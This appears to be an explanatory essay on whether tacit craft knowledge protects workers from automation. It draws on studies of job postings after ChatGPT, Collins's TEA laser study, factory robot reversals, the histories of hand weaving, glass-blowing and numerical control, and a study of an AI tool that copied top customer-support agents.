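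Bessen and colleagues also studied American job advertisements from 2014 to 2019. They looked for firms that suddenly hired many more software developers, which they took as a sign of heavy investment in the firms' own software. Afterwards, these firms asked for more skills of every kind, in both routine and non-routine jobs, whether or not the job required a degree. The firms also offered most groups of workers higher pay for comparable jobs, but there were signs that manual workers were being displaced.

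Both theories predict that automation can make a worker's remaining skills more valuable, but they differ on what happens when a machine takes over the hardest task. Autor and Thompson expect newcomers to enter the job and push pay down. In the model by Bessen and colleagues, each worker does only one task, so removing a task can't make anyone else's job easier to enter. Pay can still fall in that model if displacing workers lowers it more than gains in productivity and quality raise it.

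The evidence doesn't settle this because the two studies make different comparisons. A firm that invests in software may pay its inventory clerks more than its competitors do, even while inventory clerks' pay falls nationwide.

### Early evidence from generative AI

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey looked for the same pattern in hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate. Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled tasks and fell where it could do the specialised ones. For example, human resources specialists could hand paperwork to AI and concentrate on difficult staff disputes, while junior software engineers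 risked losing the part of their job that required scarce expertise.

In Singh's interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (2026), Klein Teeselink describes the wage result as early evidence. It compares jobs with the same number of exposed tasks, so pay may have fallen in both kinds of job, but by less where AI could do the easier tasks than where it could do the expert ones.

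The wage pattern agrees with Autor and Thompson. The evidence on jobs is harder to compare. Their model predicts that expertise-lowering automation will bring more people into an occupation, but the 6.1% fall in postings combines both kinds of automation. Postings also measure how many people firms want to hire, not how many they employ. The fall was larger in countries with strict employment protection, probably because firms unsure what AI would soon be able to do hesitated to hire people they couldn't easily dismiss. Some of the fall may therefore reflect what employers expected AI to do, before it had taken over much of the work.

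Studies of this kind also rely on people or models to assess which tasks AI can do. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three AI models used the same scoring rules, but their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work, as many craft jobs do.

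## What skilled workers know but cannot write down

A toolmaker can often hear when a grinding wheel has gone dull, but might only be able to say that the sound gets harsher. That description wouldn't help a beginner much, and would help a programmer even less. This is tacit knowledge, which people usually gain by practice and can use but cannot fully state. Codified knowledge, such as what Frederick Taylor put into his slide rules for machinists, is stated as rules that others can use without meeting the person who had it. If employers could codify most of a craft, long practice would give workers little protection.

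### Knowing how to do something

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. He rejected the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule in their heads. A person can also choose a rule well or badly. If choosing well meant consulting another rule, the person would need yet another rule to choose that one, and would never get started. So people must be able to do some things well without consulting a rule. Ryle pointed out that someone can tell good jokes without being able to say what makes a joke good.

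Not all philosophers accept that knowing how to do something differs from knowing a fact. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a certain way of moving is a way to ride it. But the rider may still be unable to put that way of moving into words, so their argument doesn't help an engineer who wants to write it down.

The 2003 definition of non-routine tasks draws on Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Polanyi also used the bicycle as an example, and explained its physics in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the fall, and for a given lean, the radius of the curve should increase in proportion to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this, and learning it doesn't make them better at cycling.

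Even when nobody who has a skill can explain it, an outsider can sometimes work it out by studying it, so tacit knowledge doesn't always protect craft workers from automation. In Polanyi's example, cyclists can't state the rule they follow to keep their balance, but Polanyi himself could, and engineers have since built robots that keep a bicycle upright by calculation.

Polanyi thought that an art nobody can specify in detail passes "only by example from master to apprentice" (quoted in Ide, 2026, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*). The apprentice picks up rules that even the master doesn't know explicitly. Operating a machine can also require this kind of skill. Polanyi watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a whole year to make one flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working well in Germany.

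### Copying a laser

The best-known study of tacit knowledge, *The TEA Set* by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), traces how physicists in British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The hard part is getting electricity to pass evenly through the gas instead of jumping across it as a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory first managed this in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment was ordinary and cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

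Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later interviewed people at five in North America. Although plenty had been written about the laser by then, nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or one of the two had sent somebody to work at the other. Twice, scientists tried to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built one, and failed. Another group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work, and they gave up when they couldn't find out why.

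Some of the missing knowledge was trivial once somebody noticed it. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave the example of the capacitor, a large, heavy component that stores electric charge. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart they should be, so someone working from one would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, which slowed the pulse of current too much for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

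The instructions could also be too exact. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated the loss from not knowing that rough electrodes would work at perhaps six months and £2,000.

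The experts couldn't have written perfect instructions. One had four theories of how the laser worked, all contradicting each other. Many also didn't want to give complete instructions. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains enough to show that you have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists elsewhere answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned very little.

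The laser case mixes knowledge that nobody could state with knowledge that people kept to themselves, and Collins couldn't say how much of the failure came from each. He thought the field illustrated his point unusually well because it was too new for scientists to have learned the unwritten parts as students. He did not claim that written sources could never be enough. One later article included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it first phoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were right.

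In a more extreme case, Western laboratories needed about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a piece of sapphire keeps vibrating. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial in Nature, called the importance of such knowledge moot. Some scepticism seems right, since the two sides also distrusted each other, and that alone could have delayed them by years.

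In the laser study, two Canadian firms bought patent rights and received engineers' drawings and continuing advice from the inventors. The most worrying detail for a worker is that one British laboratory, after failing to build a laser, bought one instead and never learned the skill because it no longer needed to.

### Secrets, bodies and communities

Collins later sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010):

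- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, because they are keeping it secret, do it out of habit, or don't realise that anyone needs to be told. The length of the capacitor's wire fits this description.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, include the knowledge that scientists need to build and handle their equipment.
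- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living or working in it. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes this as well as balance, since what drivers and cyclists expect of each other differs from city to city.

These categories don't protect workers equally. An engineer can uncover much relational knowledge by watching closely and asking many questions. As for somatic knowledge, Collins saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do what a worker's body does, even if the worker can't describe it. He thought only collective knowledge was out of reach for a machine that takes no part in society.

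Most of a toolmaker's manual skill is somatic, so on Collins's account it is safe from automation only until somebody builds the right machine. The toolmaker also has some collective knowledge, such as which flaws a particular customer will tolerate, but a receptionist or bartender may well have more, and neither of those jobs takes years to learn.

Real cases are hard to classify. Taber's (2013) review of the book gives the craft knowledge that scientists carry between laboratories as an example of the collective kind. That label may fit a laboratory's sense of what counts as a good result, but it seems wrong for knowledge of how long a wire should be.

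### Where the programmer gets stuck

Suppose a firm wants to program a machine to do a toolmaker's last job on a die, which is to fit the two halves together. The toolmaker tells the programmer to take off a little metal wherever the halves touch too hard, until they sit right. How much to take off depends on the steel, the shape and how the last cut went, and the toolmaker has never had to put any of that into numbers.

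The programmer then asks what can go wrong. The toolmaker remembers ten problems and knows many more, but will recognise those only when they turn up, such as a part that is still warm from grinding and so slightly too big. A machine that follows rules needs every exception listed in advance. If it meets one that isn't listed, it carries on as though nothing were wrong. Even if the rules cover 99% of what can happen at each of 50 cuts, about two dies in five will still run into something they don't cover.

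Finally, the machine needs a rule for when to stop. To judge whether a die is finished, the toolmaker runs a thumb across the join or looks at how dye has rubbed off one half onto the other. Sensors can measure a surface far more finely than a thumb can, but somebody has to specify which measurements make a good die. If nobody can, the machine can't be programmed to stop at the right point.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Ide quotes, thinks no set of instructions can ever be complete, partly because writing a complete one would cost too much. This cost is a weaker obstacle than Polanyi's because, like the cost of a machine, it matters less the more often a firm repeats the task. It would hold back a shop making a single die far more than a textile factory.

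David Autor named this argument in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He argued that the hardest tasks to automate have been those people understand only tacitly, from cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl to writing a persuasive paragraph. Computers therefore replaced clerks and production workers, whose tasks followed known rules, while employment grew both in professional and managerial jobs and in jobs such as cleaning, caring and serving food.

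Tacit knowledge can therefore protect a job from automation without making it well paid. Cleaners are badly paid even though their work is hard to automate, because nearly any adult can do it. Autor also described getting around the paradox by simplifying a machine's surroundings so that it meets few exceptions, or by letting computers learn from examples instead of rules.

### Things that one-year-olds can do

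The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get computers to play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are still rather bad at it, so machines can catch up more easily.

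Moravec's paradox overlaps with Polanyi's, but they don't cover all the same skills. Someone who adds up a column of figures can explain every step, but someone who picks up a wet glass can't, and couldn't have learned how from an explanation. Judging whether a contract is fair is also tacit, but it involves almost no perception or movement. If Moravec was right that perception and movement are hard to automate, craft workers owe part of their protection to abilities that packers also have.

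Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to turn the paradox into numbers. Three AI models scored some 19,000 tasks from O*NET on four questions:

- How much do people differ in how well they do the task? Schaal took large differences as a sign that the ability evolved recently.
- How much data is there for training an AI?
- How much tacit knowledge does the task need?
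- How big an advantage does the human brain have over present AI methods?

Each answer got a score from 0 to 2, and Schaal averaged the scores with equal weight. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed groups of occupations, and maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least exposed. The lowest-scoring individual occupations included riggers, power-line installers and people who split rock in quarries.

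Tacit knowledge may have little to do with this result, although the result seems to support the idea that craft is safe. Schaal says in some passages that tacit knowledge rises with pay and in another that it falls. The most likely explanation is that a high score for tacit knowledge means that a task needs little of it. If so, the better-paid jobs that the index ranks as most exposed tend to need more tacit knowledge, and builders and repairers rank as safe because of the index's other three factors.

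The scores are also opinions from AI models, the same kind of system whose effects they are supposed to predict. They agree fairly well with an earlier index (a correlation of 0.72), but AI and human raters produced that index in much the same way. The models saw only a job title and a written description of each task, which is a poor basis for judging the part of the work that nobody has written down.

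### Factories that took robots out

From 2015, Boeing used robots for one of the most repetitive jobs in aircraft assembly, drilling holes in the fuselage panels of its 777 and filling them with fasteners. Mechanics had done this with hand-held tools, about 50,000 times per aircraft according to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*. The robots worked in pairs, one outside the fuselage and one inside, and had to stay exactly in step, but often didn't. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019), overtime rose and some jobs were still unfinished when the aircraft left the factory.

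In 2019 Boeing began to replace the robots on the forward and rear sections. Mechanics now fix flexible tracks to the outside of the fuselage, a computer-controlled drill runs along them, and people put in the fasteners by hand. A machine still does the drilling, though headlines presented the change as a victory for humans. Boeing reported that the new method needs less work by hand than the robots did, presumably because people had spent so long helping the robots and correcting their mistakes. Boeing planned no change in the number of staff.

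The robots failed mainly at coordination, which seems to involve little craft. They also failed because the supplier's experience was in cars, this was Boeing's first serious attempt at this kind of automation, and the company introduced it on a line that was already building aircraft, together with a new way of aligning the panels. Boeing also helped the mechanics by replacing some rivets with fasteners that are easier to fit, and robots still assemble the middle section of the fuselage. The case therefore does not look like a simple win for human skill, although Boeing published its account to defend the quality of the aircraft and so has reasons to describe every change as an improvement.

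Tesla's trouble in 2018 is better evidence for Moravec. The company was months behind with its Model 3, and had built a robot with a vision system to lay fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. Elon Musk told investors that the mats were basically fluff and said, "Human hands are way better at doing that" (Fortune, 2018). A limp mat never has quite the same shape twice, so a machine can't handle it by repeating one fixed movement. A person needs hardly any training to pick one up. The task was about as narrow as a task can be, but the robot failed at it because it lacked a skill that almost everybody has.

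Tesla admitted in its *TSLA Update Letter 2018 1Q* (2018) to "adding too much automation too quickly". It had gone back to manual or partly automated work on portions of the battery module line, in part of the factory's system for moving materials, and in two steps of final assembly. Tesla also scrapped a complicated network of conveyor belts. Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* that the company had put too much new technology into the car at once. Later that year, Tesla added an assembly line in a tent, where people did more of the work by hand.

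Bad planning explains a lot of this. Musk said in a 2021 interview that the mats made no difference to the noise in the car, so Tesla stopped fitting them, and neither robots nor people had to pick them up any more. On Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), he stressed that the vast majority of production was still automated. Tesla also said the manual steps would last only until it could get full automation to work.

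Toyota is the only one of these companies that brought back handwork for the sake of the skill. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the company had set up about 100 workspaces in its Japanese factories where people did by hand what machines normally did. At one plant, workers hammered red-hot metal into crankshafts. Mitsuru Kawai, the veteran in charge of the project, worried that people who only fed parts into machines no longer understood the process well enough to improve it. Toyota had also just recalled millions of cars after a period of very fast growth, which gave its managers other reasons to go back to basics.

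What the crankshaft workers learned helped Toyota cut waste and make the automated line much shorter. So the company kept some craft to automate better. This is good news for a few experienced people who can teach a machine its job, but it doesn't suggest that Toyota will ever need many of them.

These cases also made the news because they were surprising. Factories where robots took over a job and kept it are much more common but are rarely reported, so a handful of reversals can't show how often tacit knowledge stops automation.

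### The skill in "unskilled" work

Workers in jobs that employers call unskilled also have tacit knowledge. For *Know-How on the Job* (1978), the sociologist Ken Kusterer spent time with such workers, including bank tellers and machine operators at a paper cone factory. The procedures for an ordinary day were easy to learn. But ordinary days were rarer than the job description implied, and workers had also learned to handle everything else, such as poor paper or a machine that was about to jam. They learned much of this from other workers, and managers knew little about it.

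Sabine Pfeiffer reached a similar conclusion about German factories in *Robots, Industry 4.0 and Humans* (2016). She found that assembly work, which economists usually class as routine, takes far more experience and judgement than that label suggests. It often takes even more on highly automated lines, because somebody has to notice trouble before the line stops. Pfeiffer combined case studies with a survey of about 20,000 workers in all kinds of jobs, with questions such as how often they had to deal with unexpected problems.

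If people in narrow jobs also rely on practised judgement, and machines have replaced many of them anyway, then tacit knowledge can't be what protects a worker. This is a serious objection to the contrast between narrow jobs and craft jobs. One possible reply is that a toolmaker has much more tacit knowledge, which is probably true. But nobody has a good way to measure the difference, and O*NET's task lists and the scores built on them leave out most of what Kusterer described.

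Employers rarely pay for the tacit knowledge that workers in narrow jobs pick up. A new packer is fast enough after a few days, so the factory has to pay for roughly that level of skill and gets whatever the packer learns over the next two years for free. The packer can't sell that knowledge elsewhere either. Ide assumes that outsiders can tell how good an expert is, even though they can't see what the expert knows. That is reasonable for a banker with a record of successful deals or a toolmaker who has served an apprenticeship, but a packer who has learned that sleeves stick together in damp weather has no certificate to prove it.

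Workers may also have good reasons to keep quiet. A packer who finds a trick that saves ten minutes an hour can use the time to rest, but a manager who hears about it may raise everyone's target. Taylor complained that workers deliberately kept their employers ignorant of how fast a job could go. But an employer deciding whether to buy a machine can't count hidden skill in the worker's favour, because the engineer who studies the job sees only somebody putting shirts into sleeves.

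The packing machine saves the factory $9,400 a year at a million shirts. But suppose the packers have also been pulling out stained shirts, one in every 200, without being asked. That is 5,000 shirts a year, and if customers would otherwise return them at a cost to the factory of $3 each, the packers have been saving it $15,000 a year. The machine packs the stained shirts with the rest, so the factory loses $5,600 a year by using it. Managers find this out from the returns, some months after the packers have left.

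The factory could hire the packers back. But a camera that spots stains might cost $5,000 a year, and with it the machine would save $4,400 a year. Or the factory could find the source of the stains and move the oil can. The packers' knowledge was worth more than the machine appeared to save, but it applied to a way of packing shirts that the factory no longer uses.

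## How redesigned processes made craft skills unnecessary

Craft skills have sometimes lost their value because a redesigned process no longer required them. Metal goods once needed skilled fitters, who adjusted the parts by hand until they went together. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) explain in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* that nineteenth-century machine tools eventually made parts so nearly identical that they fitted without adjustment. The fitters' skill was still as hard to put into words, but factories no longer needed it, so nobody had to build a machine that could do what a fitter did.

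Sound films similarly reduced the need for cinema musicians, whose employment fell by about half, according to the economist Jerome's *The Effects of Mechanization* (1934). No machine had to reproduce the musicians' skills, because each film now came with recorded music and one orchestra could serve every cinema that showed it.

Tacit knowledge therefore protects workers only while making the product still depends on it. It is harder to say how often redesign made this knowledge unnecessary, because in some of the best-known cases the machine copied much of the old method.

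### Hand-loom weavers

The hand-loom weavers of the British cotton industry are the usual example of craft workers ruined by a machine. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) collects the evidence on their numbers and pay.

| | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Hand-loom weavers' weekly earnings (shillings and pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Very few | 20s |
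| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 8s 3d |
| Early 1830s | About 250,000 | At least 100,000 | 6s 3d |

After allowing for prices, weavers' earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Cotton workers in factories earned about 10 shillings a week throughout.

Power looms were too rare to have started this fall in weavers' pay. A parliamentary inquiry put weavers' income at nearly 27 shillings a week around 1800, so their pay was probably already falling by 1806, when hand looms still produced almost all British cotton cloth. In 1813 there was only one power loom for every 88 hand-loom weavers.

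A more likely cause is that too many people took up weaving. Cheap, plentiful yarn from spinning machines created a boom in weaving, and the number of hand-loom weavers rose by 70% between 1788 and 1806. Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans, but they also say that weaving was easy to learn and generally needed little expertise. If so, most cotton weaving was not a craft job in the sense used here, and its collapse is weak evidence about whether craft resists machines.

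Low pay then helped keep hand looms in use. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, weavers' wages fell so low that manufacturers had little to gain from buying power looms. By the mid-1820s, a boy with two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a hand-loom weaver, but hundreds of thousands of people still wove by hand. Some disliked factory discipline, and few other jobs were available. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820. Brown (1990) found that living standards in the cotton industry of north-west England, including those of hand-loom weavers, did not improve until the 1840s.

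### Window-glass blowers

Glass-blowers were more clearly craft workers. In 1900, American factories made all their window glass by hand. A gatherer collected molten glass on the end of a pipe, and a blower turned it into a long cylinder. Snappers, flatteners and cutters then made the cylinder into flat panes.

Inventors had been trying to mechanise window-glass blowing since at least 1854. *Changes in Mechanization in Selected Manufacturing Industries* (Jerome, 1934) describes the first successful machine, which appeared in 1903 and blew the same kind of cylinder as the hand-blowers. It reduced the labour cost of thinner window glass by about 57%. By 1905 many hand plants had closed, and the wages of blowers and gatherers had fallen by 40%.

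The wage cut may have kept the rest of the hand trade going, as it had in weaving. A trade directory listed 2,280 hand-blowing workplaces in 1904 and 2,881 in 1907, although it was slow to record closures. Hand plants still made 44% of window glass in 1913–14. After the First World War they agreed that one group would work in the first part of the year and the other in the second. Their share fell to 24% by 1922–23 and 2% by 1926, 23 years after the machine arrived.

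Another machine, in commercial use from 1917, drew a flat sheet straight from the molten glass. There was no cylinder to blow or flatten, so cutting was the only skilled trade left. By 1929 these sheet machines had more than two and a half times the capacity of the cylinder machines.

The blowers' wages therefore fell because of a machine that imitated their method. Redesign did more harm to the flatteners, whose work the cylinder machine had not changed. Bypassing the craft this way was also difficult. Inventors had patented ways of drawing flat sheets as early as 1857 but needed another sixty years to make one profitable.

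Bottle-blowers were luckier at first. By 1905, semi-automatic machines could have replaced about 1,500 of them, but almost nobody lost work, because people were buying more bottles and the jar-blowers could switch to other shapes. By 1924–25, however, fully automatic machines made 90% of bottles and jars. Growing demand and the work on other shapes had only delayed the blowers' replacement, and a delay may be the most that craft workers can hope for once a good machine exists.

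### Machinists and numerical control

Frederick Taylor's slide rules told machinists how fast to cut, but a machinist still had to guide the tool with wheels and levers. After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate this:

- With record-playback, which General Electric invented in 1946–47, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements. The machine then repeated them.
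- With numerical control, a programmer described the part mathematically and converted the description into commands for the cutting tool. Nobody had to make the first part by hand.

Record-playback would have required a skilled machinist for every new part. Numerical control let a firm move the programming to an office and have a less skilled worker load the metal.

The historian David Noble argued that numerical control won, despite having no clear economic advantage, because the US Air Force preferred it and paid for it and because it gave managers more control over the shop floor. In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, he put military spending on its development at $62 million. He thought its backers expected programming to be trivial because they didn't realise how much machinists knew. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms.

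The Air Force also had a technical reason for its choice. It wanted helicopter rotor parts made more precisely than even skilled machinists could easily manage, and a recording was unlikely to be more precise than the machinist it copied. Early record-playback machines also had technical problems. The historian Merritt Roe Smith admired Noble's research but thought he had neglected economic explanations, according to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal Technology and Culture.

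Noble's account explains the invention of numerical control better than its later spread. Few firms outside the aircraft industry bought the early machines. Numerical control spread widely only after Japanese manufacturers designed cheaper, less precise machines in the late 1960s, mainly for firms in Japan, and microprocessors made the controls cheaper still in the mid-1970s. The US military can't have been the main reason the firms in Japan bought these machines.

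Whether machinists lost their skill depended partly on who programmed the machines. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, argued that in small workshops the same experienced machinist still planned the cuts, but with better tools. Kuttner accepted that aircraft firms had separated programming from cutting, but thought they were not typical. The journalist James Fallows replied that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment, so small workshops were not typical either.

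Later studies of individual plants also disagree. Boustan and colleagues cite one in which machine shops replaced machinists with unskilled machine tenders, and another in which plants with the new tools looked for more skilled operators. Both could be true if firms employed fewer machinists but then found that operators needed to know more than expected.

Some kinds of machine tool, such as lathes, came under computer control sooner than others, and Boustan and colleagues used this difference to study the effects on whole industries. Between 1970 and 2010, the industries that had relied most on the tools computerized early became more productive but employed fewer production workers. Demand fell for people with no more than a high school education and rose for college graduates. The job losses were mainly among non-union workers.

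In the areas most affected, men's employment in other manufacturing and in wholesale and retail trade rose enough to offset the jobs lost in metalworking. Some workers went back to college. But these figures compare places, so they can't show whether a displaced machinist got one of the new jobs or, if so, whether it paid as well.

### Was this typical?

The best-known cases of displacement are a poor guide to what usually happened. Gray's *Taking technology to task* examines a much broader change, the electrification of American manufacturing in the early twentieth century. With electric motors, factories no longer had to drive all their machines from one central power source, so managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

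Electrification reduced the relative demand for jobs that needed dexterity, which were mostly in the middle of the skill range. Among manual workers, it shifted demand toward the less skilled. But it also increased demand for clerical, numerical and planning work, so across all workers it raised the relative demand for skilled workers. These results are correlations, but they fit the long-run patent evidence from Schmidt and colleagues, who found that before the 1960s, occupations tended to grow when new technology affected their mental tasks and shrink when it affected their manual ones.

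Jerome asked 101 manufacturers which kind of labour they had saved with their most effective labour-saving change since 1920. A quarter said skilled labour, 43% said semi-skilled and 32% said unskilled. When the change affected how they made the product, and not just how they moved materials, skilled labour's share rose to 36%, twice that of unskilled labour. Jerome let the managers decide who counted as skilled, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that manufacturers generally mechanised the simplest work first.

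### Losing the value of experience

Experienced workers can also lose out when their occupation is growing. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) matched patents to the tasks of American workers and followed those workers' earnings from the early 1980s. They assumed that inventions related to routine tasks replace labour and that those related to non-routine tasks assist it.

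The table compares workers at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the median over the following five years. Figures are in percentage points.

| | Technology that replaces labour | Technology that assists labour |
|---|---|---|
| Average worker's earnings | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Average worker's chance of losing the job | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Earnings of the best-paid 5% among similar workers | About the same as average | −4.2 |
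| Their chance of losing the job | About the same as average | +3.8 |

Technology that assists labour raised total employment and wages in the affected occupations but had no clear effect on workers in the lower half of the pay range. The gains apparently went to newcomers and the losses to older and better-paid workers. Kogan and colleagues, like Schmidt and colleagues, attribute these losses to skills that were tied to the old method. A toolmaker paid extra for being the best hand-grinder in the shop would lose that advantage if a new grinding machine needed different skills, even if the shop then hired more toolmakers.

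These losses were largest among white-collar workers, so the toolmaker is only an illustration. The results also depend on the assumption that an invention related to non-routine work helps the people who do it. Some of those inventions may have replaced these workers instead, which would also explain why the best-paid workers lost the most.

### When a craft survives

Manufacturers can redesign a process most easily when they control the material, the surroundings and the product. Crafts have tended to last where at least one of these keeps changing.

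Many hand trades have survived because their products varied. Jerome found that American glassworkers still made small orders, oddly shaped bottles and novelties by hand in the 1930s. In 1840, people still doubted that machines would ever weave fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion (*The Industrial Revolution*). But variety protects hand trades less as machines become more flexible. Kuttner estimated that numerical control suited batches of 50 to 2,000 metal parts, too few to justify a special machine. Skilled handwork remained profitable only for smaller batches.

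Craft skills are better protected where nobody can standardise the conditions of the work. Meat-packers kept a lot of handwork because no two carcasses are alike. Repairs and work on old buildings are also hard to standardise. A builder can order doors for a new house already hung in their frames, but a carpenter working on an old house has to trim each door to fit a frame that is no longer square. Machines also create repair work. In 88 factories that Jerome surveyed, machine repairers made up 4% of the workforce but about 15% of the skilled workers.

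When faults are costly, employers may keep relying on craft skill or have a reason to replace it. Makers of special steels in the 1920s needed responsible, highly skilled people to supervise temperatures and chemical reactions. But the Air Force turned to numerical control because it needed more precision than machinists could easily provide.

Some customers will pay for handwork, though Jerome thought that prejudice against machine-made goods often faded once the early faults were fixed. Hand-blowers kept making glass chimneys for oil lamps, partly because they could vary the thickness of the glass and partly because the market was shrinking, so nobody had much reason to develop a better machine. A craft that survives in a shrinking market may not provide much of a living.

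Machinists' median pay in the United States in May 2025 was about 15% above the median for all occupations, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to hold roughly steady until 2035. The trade survived because many machinists now set up and run the computer-controlled machines that threatened it. Toolmakers make even more varied products, but the Bureau expects their trade to shrink.

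## How machines learn skills from examples of human work

Employers can redesign a process so that it no longer needs a craft skill, or they can keep the process and use machine learning to copy the skill from recordings of people using it. Nobody has to state the rules behind the skill, so it matters less that skilled workers can't fully explain what they know.

Take the toolmaker fitting together the two halves of a die, who couldn't tell a programmer how much metal to take off. A developer could instead record a few thousand fittings, including how the marks of dye looked each time and how much metal the toolmaker then removed. Training a model on these recordings means adjusting its internal numbers to make this average as small as possible:

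[(f(s₁) − a₁)² + (f(s₂) − a₂)² + … + (f(sₙ) − aₙ)²] / n

Here s is the situation in one recording, a is what the toolmaker did, and f(s) is what the model would have done. If the toolmaker took off five thousandths of a millimetre and the model would have taken off eight, the difference is three, and that recording adds its square, 9, to the sum. After enough adjustment, the model may do much the same as the toolmaker, but nobody can read a rule off its millions of numbers, so the knowledge is still tacit in a sense, although the employer now has a copy of it.

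The programmer also needed a rule for when to stop. Recordings can supply this too if somebody has noted which dies later worked in the press. Exceptions are a bigger problem, because the model has no example of how to handle a fault that never came up during recording. The recordings also have to include whatever the toolmaker was responding to, so a silent video won't help if the toolmaker was listening to the grinding wheel.

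### Copying the best customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the main evidence that a model can pass on skilled workers' practice. It studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of which agents spent working out what was wrong. The best agents asked more questions before they suggested anything.

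The developers of the AI tool started with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it further on past chats between agents and customers, labeled by whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. These agents didn't have to explain how they calmed an angry customer, because the model learned from examples of their work. The tool suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents, and agents could ignore it.

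The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people were available to train the agents, so members of the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had the tool with those still waiting for it, while allowing for each agent's usual performance and growing experience.

The tool raised the average number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

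One would expect this if the tool was passing on the best agents' habits, since those agents already had them. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the skilled ones. When technical faults shut the tool down, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They seem to have learned part of the experts' practice without working beside them.

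Some of the gain may have come simply from the tool's document search, which gave agents quicker access to knowledge that the company had already codified. The choice of agents may also have inflated the estimate, because managers decided who got the tool first, and the agents who eventually received it had been solving more problems per hour than those who never did. However, the estimated gain was larger when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date each agent's team first got access, which depended less on the manager's opinion of that agent.

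The finding about experts is more worrying for craft workers, because if novices can quickly learn much of what the best agents know, that knowledge becomes less scarce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay or on whom the firm hired, so they couldn't show whether this happened. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top agents work.

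Copying experts could eventually become less effective. The best agents followed the tool's suggestions more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop finding their own solutions, the next model will have fewer good examples of how to solve new problems.

### Writing down skills for AI agents

Employers without millions of recorded chats can try to get the knowledge directly from the expert and put it into an "agent skill", a package of instructions and examples for a particular kind of work. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks largely by itself, then uses the package when doing that work. Like Taylor's slide rules, an agent skill is codified knowledge. But its instructions can probably leave out a lot, because the underlying model has already learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing about work.

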